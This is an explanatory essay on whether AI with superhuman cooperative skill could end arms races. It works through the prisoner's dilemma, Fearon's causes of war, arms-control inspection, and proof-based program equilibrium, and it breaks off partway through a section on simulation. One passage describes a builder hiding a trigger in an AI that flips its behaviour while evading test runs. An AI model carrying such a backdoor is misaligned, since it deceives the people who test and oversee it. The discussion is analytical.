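# Could AI systems with superhuman cooperative ability prevent arms races and destructive conflict?

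## The claim that AI could solve problems of cooperation

In a cooperation problem, several parties could all do better than they are doing, but they fail to. Arms races are the standard example. Two rival states spend heavily on weapons and end up about as secure against each other as before. Both would have preferred to keep the money, yet neither stops. Wars, trade disputes and poor preparation for pandemics are often cooperation problems too. Some researchers expect advanced AI to help solve these problems, because AI systems might be able to make each other promises that people and governments cannot.

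The boldest form of the idea is the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that outperforms people at most tasks. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described the hypothesis in a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. It holds that as AI develops into AGI, it will become so good at cooperation that AGIs can solve global coordination problems among themselves. This ability would be a by-product of general ability, so nobody would have to aim for it. Dafoe offers the hypothesis as something to examine, and he has doubts about it. If it is true, developers and governments can concentrate on making AI safe and rely on AGIs to prevent arms races. Otherwise, very capable AIs that do exactly what their owners want could still arm and fight on their owners' behalf.

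Milder versions of the claim are easier to defend. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes that AI systems join the international networks of experts who help keep arms control going between adversaries. These systems would assist diplomats, whereas under the super-cooperative hypothesis AI would remove the problem diplomats work on.

### A trap with two players

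The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest model of the difficulty. Two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or to arm, which game theorists usually call "cooperate" and "defect". The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A arms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by arming. If B arms, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by arming. A gets more by arming either way, and the same is true for B, so both arm and each gets 1.

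That outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing only its own choice. A move from 1, 1 to 3, 3 would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A move from 3, 3 to 5, 0 would not, because B would lose. A multiagent trap is any situation like this one, in which each party's best choice, given the others' choices, leaves all of them worse off than an available alternative. *When would AGIs engage in conflict* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) similarly defines costly conflict as conflict where there is some outcome that everyone involved prefers to the one they got.

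*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that no amount of extra understanding or communication helps in this dilemma, because both sides already know every payoff in the table. Even if A promises to hold back and B believes the promise, B will still prefer a payoff of 5 to one of 3. Social scientists call this a commitment problem, in which the parties miss a mutually beneficial deal because at least one of them would later gain by breaking it.

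A commitment is an arrangement that restricts or penalises one's own later choices, and only some commitments help here. Suppose A dismantles its weapons factories, so it can only hold back. B then gets 3 if it holds back and 5 if it arms, so it arms, and A gets 0. A conditional commitment, whose content depends on what the other party has bound itself to do, works much better. Suppose A commits to hold back if and only if B does. B then gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both arm, so self-interest leads it to hold back.

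B also has to believe A's commitment. A commitment is credible when others believe it because the party making it will be able and motivated, or forced, to carry it out. The payoffs can be used to estimate roughly how confident B needs to be. Let *q* be the probability that A's conditional commitment is genuine, and suppose that A arms regardless if it is not. Holding back earns B 3*q* on average, while arming earns 1 in either case, so B should hold back whenever *q* is above one third. This threshold is low only because the table assigns 0 to being caught unarmed, barely below the 1 for mutual arming. A state that expected to be conquered if caught unarmed would need to be nearly certain that the commitment was genuine.

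Repetition is the other classic solution. Suppose the game goes on indefinitely and each side will respond to the other's first breach by arming permanently. Breaking the deal brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, while keeping it brings 3 every round. Keeping the deal is therefore better as long as each side values a payoff next round at more than half of the same payoff now. Cooperation fails if both sides can foresee a last round, because neither has a reason to hold back in that round, and therefore neither has a reason to do so in the round before, and so on back to the first.

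Some rivalries do not have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks mutual restraint above a one-sided lead, which makes the AI race a "stag hunt", a game in which mutual restraint is an equilibrium and the parties only need enough confidence in each other to choose it. But a technology that is supposed to solve global coordination problems in general must also handle the prisoner's dilemma, which is harder.

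### Skill is not kindness

Dafoe distinguishes a cooperative disposition, such as generosity or kindness, from cooperative skill, which is the ability to find and secure outcomes that leave all parties to an interaction better off. A hard-nosed negotiator can have plenty of this skill. Dafoe drew the distinction when Rob Wiblin, the host of 80,000 Hours, asked whether AI was already cooperative, given that chatbots are polite and eager to help. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that Dafoe helped to found, likewise defines "cooperative intelligence" as a set of skills.

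The distinction matters because the AIs that bargain over anything important will be delegates, each acting for a principal, such as a person, a firm or a state. Dafoe says that in a negotiation he would want his own AI to be "a faithful delegate to the interests of the principal" rather than nice. The payoffs in the table show why. Suppose a delegate values the rival's payoff as much as its own side's. If the rival arms, this delegate holds back, because the two payoffs then total 5 (0 + 5), whereas arming would bring the total to 2 (1 + 1). Its principal gets 0. No government would keep such a delegate for long, and the rival would have every reason to arm until it was replaced. A faithful delegate with cooperative skill would look for a way to hold back only on condition that the rival did too, and would get 3 for its principal.

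An AI system's faithfulness to its principal is not enough to get the parties out of the trap either. AI alignment works on making an AI system do what its principal intends. Dafoe and colleagues call this a "vertical" problem, between a human above and a machine below, whereas cooperation among several principals with different preferences is "horizontal". Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) state in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning AI agents with different actors is not enough to prevent conflict if those actors' interests diverge.

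Dafoe gives coordination more weight than most alignment researchers would. He imagines that developers solve alignment only 90%, so that people can trust AI within certain limits, but that humanity is coordinated well enough to keep its AI within them. If alignment were perfect but there were no coordination, each great power would own a powerful system that served its side of the conflict. He calls global coordination "almost a necessary and sufficient condition" for a good outcome. The "sufficient" half is a stretch, since a coordinated humanity can still misjudge those limits, but the argument explains why someone in his position worries about cooperation.

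### Four capabilities

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, written by researchers at DeepMind and the universities of Oxford and Waterloo for a workshop in December 2020, was an attempt to found a research field. It began with the complaint that AI research had become known for its successes in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, Go, poker and StarCraft. Such games leave no room for cooperation, and they are rare. Of the 144 distinct two-player games with two choices each, classified by how the players rank the outcomes, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Yet Dafoe and colleagues found that around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers.

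They sorted the abilities that cooperation requires under four headings, and the headings are useful because each matches a different way of failing.

Understanding is the ability to predict what others will do and what they want. Suppose two researchers would like to collaborate, but only one cares which problem they work on. If the other does not know this preference, they may choose different problems, which leaves both worse off. Communication helps when both parties know the payoffs but several outcomes are stable. In the stag hunt, for example, announcing that one will hunt the stag gives the partner a reason to do the same, which gives the speaker a reason to follow through. Communication is less effective when interests conflict. In Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, a driver can pretend not to hear the other.

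Commitment helps in cases like the prisoner's dilemma, where parties can fail to cooperate even with all the information they could want. Commitments can be "soft", such as a penalty for breaking one's word, or "hard", such as burning one's boats so that retreat is impossible. Conditional commitments are more powerful but also more difficult, because they bind a party to a pattern of behaviour rather than a single act. For example, under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each member US state promises its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states promise the same. Commitment is also the capability with the most obvious potential for harm, because a party that can bind itself to a deal can also bind itself to a coercive threat, as the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges.

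The fourth heading, institutions, covers conventions, norms, courts and treaties, which are rules that provide the other three abilities or change the payoffs. Dafoe and colleagues report a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing institutions, or "changing the game", is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

The paper claimed only that early research on these abilities would be worthwhile. People later disputed whether such early investment is wise, with one side arguing that it is unnecessary because AI will acquire the skill anyway. Dafoe attributes this argument to Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, and to the researcher Carl Shulman.

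### What the strong version needs

The most ambitious proposal for cooperation between AIs is that they merge, which would remove the need for promises. Wei Dai, in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), suggests that AIs could do this by combining their utility functions (the numerical scores by which each ranks outcomes) and then acting as a single agent. He notes that people had discussed the idea since at least 2009. In the table above, a merged agent that added up both payoffs would compare totals of 6, 5 and 2 and hold back on both sides, and there would be no second party who could cheat. Jonathan Paulson, in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023), replies that AIs may have no explicit utility functions to combine, so merging is not obviously more feasible for them than for humans.

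Dafoe relayed Shulman's version to 80,000 Hours as probably the most compelling story he had heard. It does not require a merger. Instead, the two sides' AIs jointly build a third AI in a way that lets each verify that it has no secret bias towards the other side. Both sides then hand decisions over to the third AI. This in effect carries out the conditional commitment, because the same system decides for both sides and so neither holds back alone.

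For any of this to dissolve arms races by default, several things have to be true at once.

The most plausible of the requirements is that general ability must bring cooperative skill with it. An agent that cannot strike deals is bad at its job, so developers have a commercial reason to improve this ability, and Dafoe grants that almost any path of development will produce some cooperative skill. How much is less clear. He thinks of AGI as a large space of possible systems, which could include one that is far beyond human level in materials science but an amateur at cooperation.

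Cooperative skill must also include the ability to make binding commitments. A system that understands its rival perfectly and drafts excellent treaties does not resolve the prisoner's dilemma if neither side can commit to complying. Robert Powell, a game theorist whom Dafoe cites, argued that every cooperation problem is a commitment problem, since the parties could always solve it if they could bind themselves to accept a judge's ruling. Wiblin fairly objects that people who study the dangers of AGI keep concluding that the world needs a solution to the commitment problem, which humanity has never solved, and that identifying this need is not a strategy. The hypothesis therefore needs some reason to think that AIs can solve the commitment problem.

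Each side also has to be able to check the other's AI, or the jointly built one. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman expected this to be relatively easy in a technologically mature world, where every party can train its own advisers from textbook knowledge, but very hard early on, when one country or company is ahead. Those behind cannot assess the leader's system, and the leader does not want to hand over what gives it leverage.

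The governments that the AIs represent must also commit to what the AIs agree. An agreement between two AIs changes nothing if either government can later overrule its AI, so states must be willing to give up that option and able to show that they have. All of this must happen before one state gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its preferred outcome on rivals and keep it in place. That state would have little need for its rivals' consent, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) finds that its promises not to exploit its power would be hard to make credible if rivals were already confident that it would.

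The hypothesis can hold even if AIs' cooperative ability is limited, though critics sometimes argue as if it had to be unlimited. In a forum exchange about the claim that begins *The fact that AIs will be able to coordinate well*, Matthew Barnett objected that the ability to coordinate is a matter of degree and should not be expected to be roughly infinite at the start. The reply was that sufficiently advanced AIs could still end up as something like a single agent, even if the ability grows gradually. Both points seem right, and together they shift the disagreement from whether AIs will coordinate that well to when they will.

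### Better than people, or worse

Dafoe thinks most people start by assuming that AIs will cooperate better than humans, and there are decent grounds for this. Software is easy to copy, which Hammond and colleagues call a fundamental fact about AI systems. A rival could therefore, in principle, run a copy of an AI delegate through thousands of imagined crises to see what it does, which nobody can do with a foreign minister. AIs can also exchange, in moments, far more information than human negotiators would have the patience for. Dafoe and colleagues add that machines may respond to each other's strategies more readily and stick more closely to rational choice. But speed is also a danger, since two military AIs could go through a whole cycle of threat and escalation in minutes, before any human could step in.

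The argument for the opposite view begins with how much people have in common. Humans share a biology and, to a large extent, a culture. They can read each other's faces, and a democracy's rivals can read its newspapers. Human goals also fall within a narrow range. Most people, for instance, would refuse to bet a whole company on a coin toss that would either double its value or ruin it, because a second fortune is worth less to them than the first. An AI might value each extra unit of wealth as much as the last, in which case it would be indifferent to this bet and would take it at slightly better odds. Deterrence and bargaining between humans both rely on the assumption that the other side is averse to such risks.

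AIs may also be opaque to each other. Paulson compares two AIs reading each other's code to two people trying to cooperate by studying each other's MRI scans. They would have all the data, but without much better tools for interpreting it, they would learn very little about each other's intentions. Dafoe also asks why a party in the middle of a negotiation would let the other side look inside its AI. And a builder can hide a trigger in an AI, a particular input that flips its behaviour completely, which makes it less useful to copy the AI for testing. A thousand test runs show only what the AI does in those thousand situations, and a builder who wanted to cheat would choose a trigger that no tester was likely to try.

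## Why rivals arm and fight when both would gain from peace

The value of a more reliable promise depends on why rivals fail to make deals now. Political scientists have studied this failure most closely in the case of war, and the standard account comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon asks why rivals go to war when both know beforehand that it will take lives and money, and when they could avoid those losses by agreeing in advance to whatever settlement the fighting would eventually produce.

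He gives the example of two players who must divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each player on average, which is average winnings of $50 minus the $20 cost. Any split that gives each player more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31, is better for both than a fight.

More generally, call the whole prize 1, let *p* be A's chance of winning a war, and let *a* and *b* be the damage war would do to A and B. Fighting is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. Both therefore prefer any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* to fighting. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, so it gets wider as war becomes more destructive.

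Every dollar of the $100 that one player gets is a dollar less for the other, yet there is still a deal that both prefer to fighting. Conflicting interests are therefore not enough to explain a war. The lack of a world government is not enough either. It explains why nothing stops a state from attacking, but not why attacking would be better than a deal.

This result assumes that the prize is divisible, that neither side likes fighting or gambling for its own sake, and that each state acts as a single rational decision-maker. Fearon set aside irrational leaders and leaders who benefit from war while others suffer the harm, although he thought both mattered in practice. He found three possible explanations for war between rational states: private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes.

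### Three reasons why deals fail

A government knows things about its army and its willingness to fight that its rival does not. If both sides overrate their chances, there may be no deal both would accept. If each player in the example were certain of winning, each would hold out for $80. They could solve this by sharing what they know, but each has reasons to mislead the other. If A asked for less whenever B claimed to be ready to fight, B would make that claim every time, and A would learn nothing.

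In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", so the warning had little effect. Mobilising troops is more convincing than talking because it can start a war, so a bluffer would hesitate to do it.

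States also hide their strength. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. It could not use this knowledge to bargain for a better deal, because the Russians would not have believed its claims about the quality of its troops, and revealing its plan of attack would have ruined the plan.

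Commitment problems can cause war even when neither side has secrets. Fearon likens rival states to two gunslingers when each would gain a lot by striking first. Both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition cannot help them as it can in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate in the next round.

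A concession can create the same difficulty if it makes the other side stronger. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

Finally, some stakes may be indivisible. A dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War, and a throne can't be split into shares. Fearon found this explanation the least convincing of the three, because states can add money or other issues to a deal, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts. Nobody proposed alternating kings of Spain, which he attributes to politics and custom rather than the nature of thrones.

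### A rival on the rise

The most important commitment problem arises when one state is gaining power relative to another. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 now and 4 later. A war would settle the whole dispute for good, but each side would lose 0.5 by fighting, whoever won. The rising state would win with probability 0.5 now and 0.9 later.

If they fight now, each has an even chance of getting all 5 and loses 0.5 either way, so war is worth 2.0 to each. If the declining state waits, it can get at most 1 now, which is the entire present prize. Later, the rising state will be able to get 3.1 by fighting (0.9 × 4 − 0.5) and will not settle for less, so the declining state can get at most 0.9 then. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9, less than the 2.0 from fighting now, so the declining state attacks.

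| | Declining state | Rising state |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Waiting, on the best terms the declining state can expect | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| An even split, if both keep to it | 2.5 | 2.5 |

An even split would be better for both than war. But the rising state's half of the later prize is 2.0, and by then it could get 3.1 by fighting, so it would break the deal. Both sides correctly foresee this from the beginning. Fearon points out that the declining state in such a case may fight even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

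The rising state also loses from this, so it would bind itself if it could. Suppose it gives up the whole present prize and promises 1.05 of the later one. The declining state then expects 2.05, which is better than war. The rising state later gets 2.95 if it keeps its promise and 3.1 if it breaks it, so any penalty above 0.15 is enough to make it keep the promise. The even split would need a penalty above 1.1. A fairly weak commitment can therefore prevent a war if the parties choose terms that the rising state would gain little by breaking.

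The rising state could also give up some of its future strength. If its later chance of winning were 0.85 instead of 0.9, the declining state could get up to 2.1 by waiting. Fearon sees this logic in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that, in general, bargaining breaks down in this way when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the total minus what each side could secure by fighting now. Here the surplus is 1 (5 − 2 − 2). The rising state's payoff from war increases by 1.1, from 2.0 to 3.1, which is more than the surplus, so the states fight. If war cost each side 0.6, the shift would still be 1.1 but the surplus would be 1.2, and a peaceful deal would be possible.

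Powell showed that the same condition, a sudden shift in power, covers Fearon's other commitment problems. A gunslinger who talks instead of shooting shifts power to his opponent by giving him a chance to shoot first. Transferring a strategic island also shifts power suddenly.

He also argued that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. If a war would give A the throne with probability 0.7, both sides would do better to hold a lottery with the same odds instead of fighting. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, imagines two countries that settle a territorial dispute with one run of a war simulator they both trust. The difficulty in either case is getting the loser to hand over the prize.

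German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, and Russia could not have credibly promised to restrain itself against Austria in the Balkans once it was stronger. But the Germans also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so Fearon concludes that fear of the future made them more willing to risk war but was not its only cause. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his reasoning to states that expect a rival to develop superintelligent AI.

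### Arms races and trust

Arming poses the same puzzle as war, and it is much more common. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) puts the world's military spending in 2016 at about $2.7 trillion. Powell shows that this expense can even become a reason to fight, if defeating a rival once would cost less than deterring it forever. President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government".

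In the prisoner's dilemma given earlier, a state that armed while its rival held back got 5, compared with 3 for mutual restraint. Suppose that it gets only 2, perhaps because weapons are expensive and it has no wish to conquer anyone:

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A arms** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, in which each side arms only because it fears the other will. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same.

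Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use this model for a race to superintelligent AI. They doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh the fear of destruction, so they rely on verification, which means checking that the other side keeps its promises. In a trust dilemma these checks can be far from perfect, because neither side wants to cheat first. A state also needs less confidence in its rival as mutual restraint becomes more valuable. If restraint were worth 10 to each side instead of 3, a state would need to be only 11% sure that its rival would show restraint too.

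That is correct, but the payoff for holding back alone matters just as much. If it were −10 instead of 0, the state would need to be 58% sure that its rival would also hold back. A potentially decisive weapon makes restraint more valuable and misplaced trust more dangerous, so cooperation can still be hard in a trust dilemma.

Fearon thought that two states in a pure trust dilemma should be able to solve it by talking. But even in this table, a state that intends to arm gets 2 if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival arms, so a state has a reason to promise restraint whatever it plans to do. A state also often cannot tell whether its rival has the payoffs of a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma, in which the rival would cheat even if it felt perfectly safe. Inspection seems to solve both problems, since it can expose cheating whatever the motive.

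### Why states refuse inspection

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating does not by itself explain why agreements are so rare, because a government can dispel its rival's fear by letting inspectors in. If inspectors could go anywhere at any time, the rival would spot any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a treaty, so it would lose nothing by trying one. In their model, such a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, as long as inspection has no military side effects.

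But inspection usually does have side effects. Inspectors who check a base for banned missiles also learn how to attack it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm and another monitors it. Giving inspectors more access makes cheating easier to detect, but it also makes an attack more attractive. The monitoring state will not trust the deal if access is below some minimum, and if access is above some maximum, it would rather use what it has learned to attack than keep the peace. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal can work. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

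This trade-off between transparency and security is partly a commitment problem. If the monitoring state could bind itself not to exploit what its inspectors saw, the other state could safely show them everything.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To prove that the programmes had stopped, it would have had to open to inspectors Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and his Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the programmes and protecting him. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors. Senior American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded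 in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and spies could count them. Checking aircraft would have required inspectors, because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Britain opposed inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

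The trade-off can also become milder. When the United States and the Soviet Union first negotiated over intermediate-range missiles, in 1980–83, the Americans proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. In the second round they settled for access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987.

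These cases are good evidence that the trade-off is real and sometimes decisive, but they don't show how often. The arms races involved account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off may have caused much less of that spending. New leaders had also come to power in Moscow between the two rounds, which could also explain the missile treaty. Vaynman's book emphasises this kind of upheaval. When a government that was sure its enemy would cheat becomes unsure, a deal with strict monitoring may be worth the risk.

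Coe and Vaynman suggest that better sensors would help, as spy satellites did in the Cold War, and that a neutral monitor would also help if it reported only whether a state was complying. But both sides would have to trust the monitor, and one that is meant to be neutral may not be, as happened with the inspectors in Iraq.

Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, expects that combining monitoring with security will be harder when forces are small, as they would be in South Asia or the Middle East. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), as Katzke and Futerman summarise it, argues that arms control is least likely to succeed when a technology's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and it is used throughout a country's economy and armed forces. By that standard, AI in general is close to the worst case.

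### What better promises could fix

Perfect commitment would remove many causes of conflict. A rising state could promise not to exploit its future strength. Gunslingers could put down their guns, the loser of a lottery for the throne would give it up, and those who sent inspectors would ignore any information outside the inspection's scope. But Dafoe's claim, taken from Powell, that every cooperation problem is a commitment problem is stronger than what Powell concluded about war in 2006. Powell's article that year reduced Fearon's three explanations to two and kept private information as a separate cause.

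He was right to keep it. Suppose the two players in the $100 example could bind themselves to accept a judge's coin toss. Each would expect $50. A player who privately knew it had more than a 70% chance of winning a fight would expect more than $50 from fighting, even after paying the $20, and would refuse the coin toss. A judge who knew the true odds could offer better terms, but would have to learn them from players who have good reason to lie. Binding promises would solve part of this problem, since Japan might have revealed more in 1904 if Russia could have committed not to use the information. But they would not prevent bluffing, because that requires some way to check what each side claims.

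Powell's strongest evidence that hidden information doesn't fully explain war comes from wars that continue after that information is revealed. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years, by which time the two sides presumably knew each other's strength quite well. Britain's path to war in 1939 is also evidence, because the British became more willing to fight as they learned more about Hitler's aims. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's wish to annex land in the East: "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

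In principle, Britain and Germany could still have drawn lots with the same odds as the war and spared Europe the fighting. Powell's argument is valid, but in a case like this a government would have to be bound to surrender its country if it lost the draw, and no treaty has come near that. When goals conflict this completely, calling the obstacle a "commitment problem" is correct but of little practical help. If a government wanted its rival's destruction so badly that it counted the war itself as a gain, the losses from fighting that create the bargaining range could disappear, and then even perfectly reliable promises would not prevent the war.

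Preventing war requires a different remedy when leaders personally gain from it. Powell models a leader who takes the larger share of the country's wealth while in office and is more likely to stay there after winning a war. Such a leader may prefer a large share of the wealth left after a war to the risk of losing office in peacetime, especially if victory is likely, the war would do little damage and the office is lucrative. Powell counts this as a commitment problem too, because the leader's domestic rivals would gain by paying the leader to keep the peace if they could bind themselves to keep paying after they took power. Even a credible treaty with the foreign enemy would not bind those rivals to keep paying.

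Misjudgement may matter more than any of this. If secret information about military strength were a common cause of war, leaders in a crisis should sometimes conclude that a rival who refuses to back down is stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this. He suggested that governments may disagree about their relative strength mostly because the question is too complicated. If so, better analysis would help more than better promises. Chance also plays a part. *War Is in the Error Term*, a response to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a coin came up heads. On that view, stronger commitments would make war less likely but would not rule it out.

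The National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that hostile states will not limit weapons they consider critical to their goals, and that Washington tends to keep honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped, to protect the negotiating process (NIPP, 2026). The first objection is too sweeping, since the superpowers gave up a whole class of missiles in 1987. The second is harder to answer, because a deal in a prisoner's dilemma depends on punishing cheats, and governments may be unwilling to do so even when inspectors catch one. A commitment to punish that took effect automatically would avoid this problem.

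## Commitments written in code that the other side can read

Punishment could become automatic if each side handed its decision to a computer program and let the other side read the code first. A promise written into the code would not depend on the goodwill of whoever wrote it. Game theorists have studied this arrangement since the 1980s and have shown that two such programs can cooperate in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, with no court to enforce an agreement and no later chance to retaliate.

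The payoffs are the same as in the earlier table. Each side gets 3 if both cooperate (hold back) and 1 if both defect (arm). If only one side defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from the mathematician John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program and then outputs "cooperate" or "defect". Tennenholtz has both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

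The two texts match, so both players get 3. If B submits any other program, the texts no longer match and A's program defects. B then gets 1 if its new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are worse than 3, so B has no reason to switch, and the same goes for A. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium, a set of programs, each able to read the others, in which no player gains by replacing only its own program.

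In the ordinary dilemma, defecting is always better because A's choice has no effect on B's. Here, B's program responds to the text of A's, so if A switches to a program that defects, B's behavior changes too. This gives an exact meaning to the conditional commitment "I will cooperate if you will".

Readable code does not guarantee cooperation, though. If A submits a program that always defects, B's best response is to defect too, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

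The bigger weakness is that the two texts must match character for character. If B's programmer adds a comment or a blank line, both programs defect, even though both players wanted to cooperate. Two states whose engineers worked separately would almost certainly write different programs. They could agree on a text in advance, but if one side later fixed a bug in its copy, cooperation would end until the other side made the same change. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, calls the equilibrium fragile and unlikely to occur in practice. Players care about how the other program will behave, and comparing texts is a crude way to predict that.

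### Cooperating on proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced text comparison with mathematical proof. Their programs can cooperate with programs written quite differently, and they never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied a version with limited computing resources, which they call DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DUPOC checks whether each possible string of text, up to some maximum length, is a valid proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise.

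DUPOC cooperates with a program that always cooperates, provided that its limit is long enough for it to find a proof that the program will cooperate. It defects against a program that always defects, because the proof system proves only true statements and so no such proof exists. For the same reason, no opponent can get DUPOC to cooperate and then defect against it.

Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if the length limit is large enough. This is hard to predict because each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Any such proof would seem to have to contain a proof about a proof about a proof, without end, so that both searches fail and both programs defect. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% predicted defection.

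The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, a proof system that can prove "if there is a proof of C, then C is true" can also prove C. For most statements this doesn't help, because a proof system cannot in general prove its own reliability. But let C be "both copies of DUPOC cooperate". If there is a short enough proof of C, both copies will find it, and their code will then make them cooperate. So the "if" statement follows from the code alone. By Löb's theorem there is then a proof of C, both copies find it, and both cooperate.

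The proof of the theorem avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. For two copies of DUPOC, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Construct a sentence, *L*, which states: "If there is a proof of *L*, both programs cooperate." Logicians have a standard method for building such sentences.
2. Suppose there is a proof of *L*. Checking a proof is mechanical, so there is also a proof that *L* has a proof. Together with *L* itself, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
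3. Both programs would find that proof and cooperate. So if there is a proof of *L*, both programs cooperate. But this is exactly what *L* states, so the argument has now proved *L*.
4. Since *L* has a proof, and *L* is true, both programs cooperate.

Neither program has to retrace the other's reasoning. The argument relies only on the fact that a proof of cooperation would be enough to cause cooperation. An earlier theorem of Critch's shows that the argument still works when proofs have a maximum length, as long as the maximum is large enough, but does not specify how large it must be.

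The same logic can also produce conflict. Critch and colleagues describe the reverse of DUPOC, called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". If two copies of CUPOD have a large enough limit on proof length, they find a self-fulfilling proof that they will defect, even though the policy sounds friendlier because it gives the opponent the benefit of the doubt. With a very small limit, they would find no proof and would cooperate. Two rivals that keep the peace only because they don't understand each other well could lose it by becoming more transparent or better at analysis. Critch and colleagues advise institutions that are about to reveal their inner workings to switch from a policy like CUPOD's to one like DUPOC's first.

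DUPOC also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, although it could get 5 by defecting against them. This is a drawback because unconditional defectors survive by exploiting unconditional cooperators. A variant called PrudentBot therefore cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector.

These programs are impractical because they search for proofs by going through strings in alphabetical order, which takes exponentially longer as the proof gets longer. Critch and colleagues estimate that even a rigorous proof that a constant defector defects could run to many pages. They reply that the search can go in any order, so designers could put the known proof of mutual cooperation first, and two copies of DUPOC would finish in a fraction of a second. They are right, but this brings back some of the brittleness, because a stored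 proof applies only to the programs it was written for. They left open whether heuristic search would let two copies cooperate on an ordinary computer.

### Cooperating by simulation

A program could also predict its opponent by running it. The obvious version, "run the other program against this one and copy what it does", fails when two copies meet. A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on forever, so neither produces an answer.

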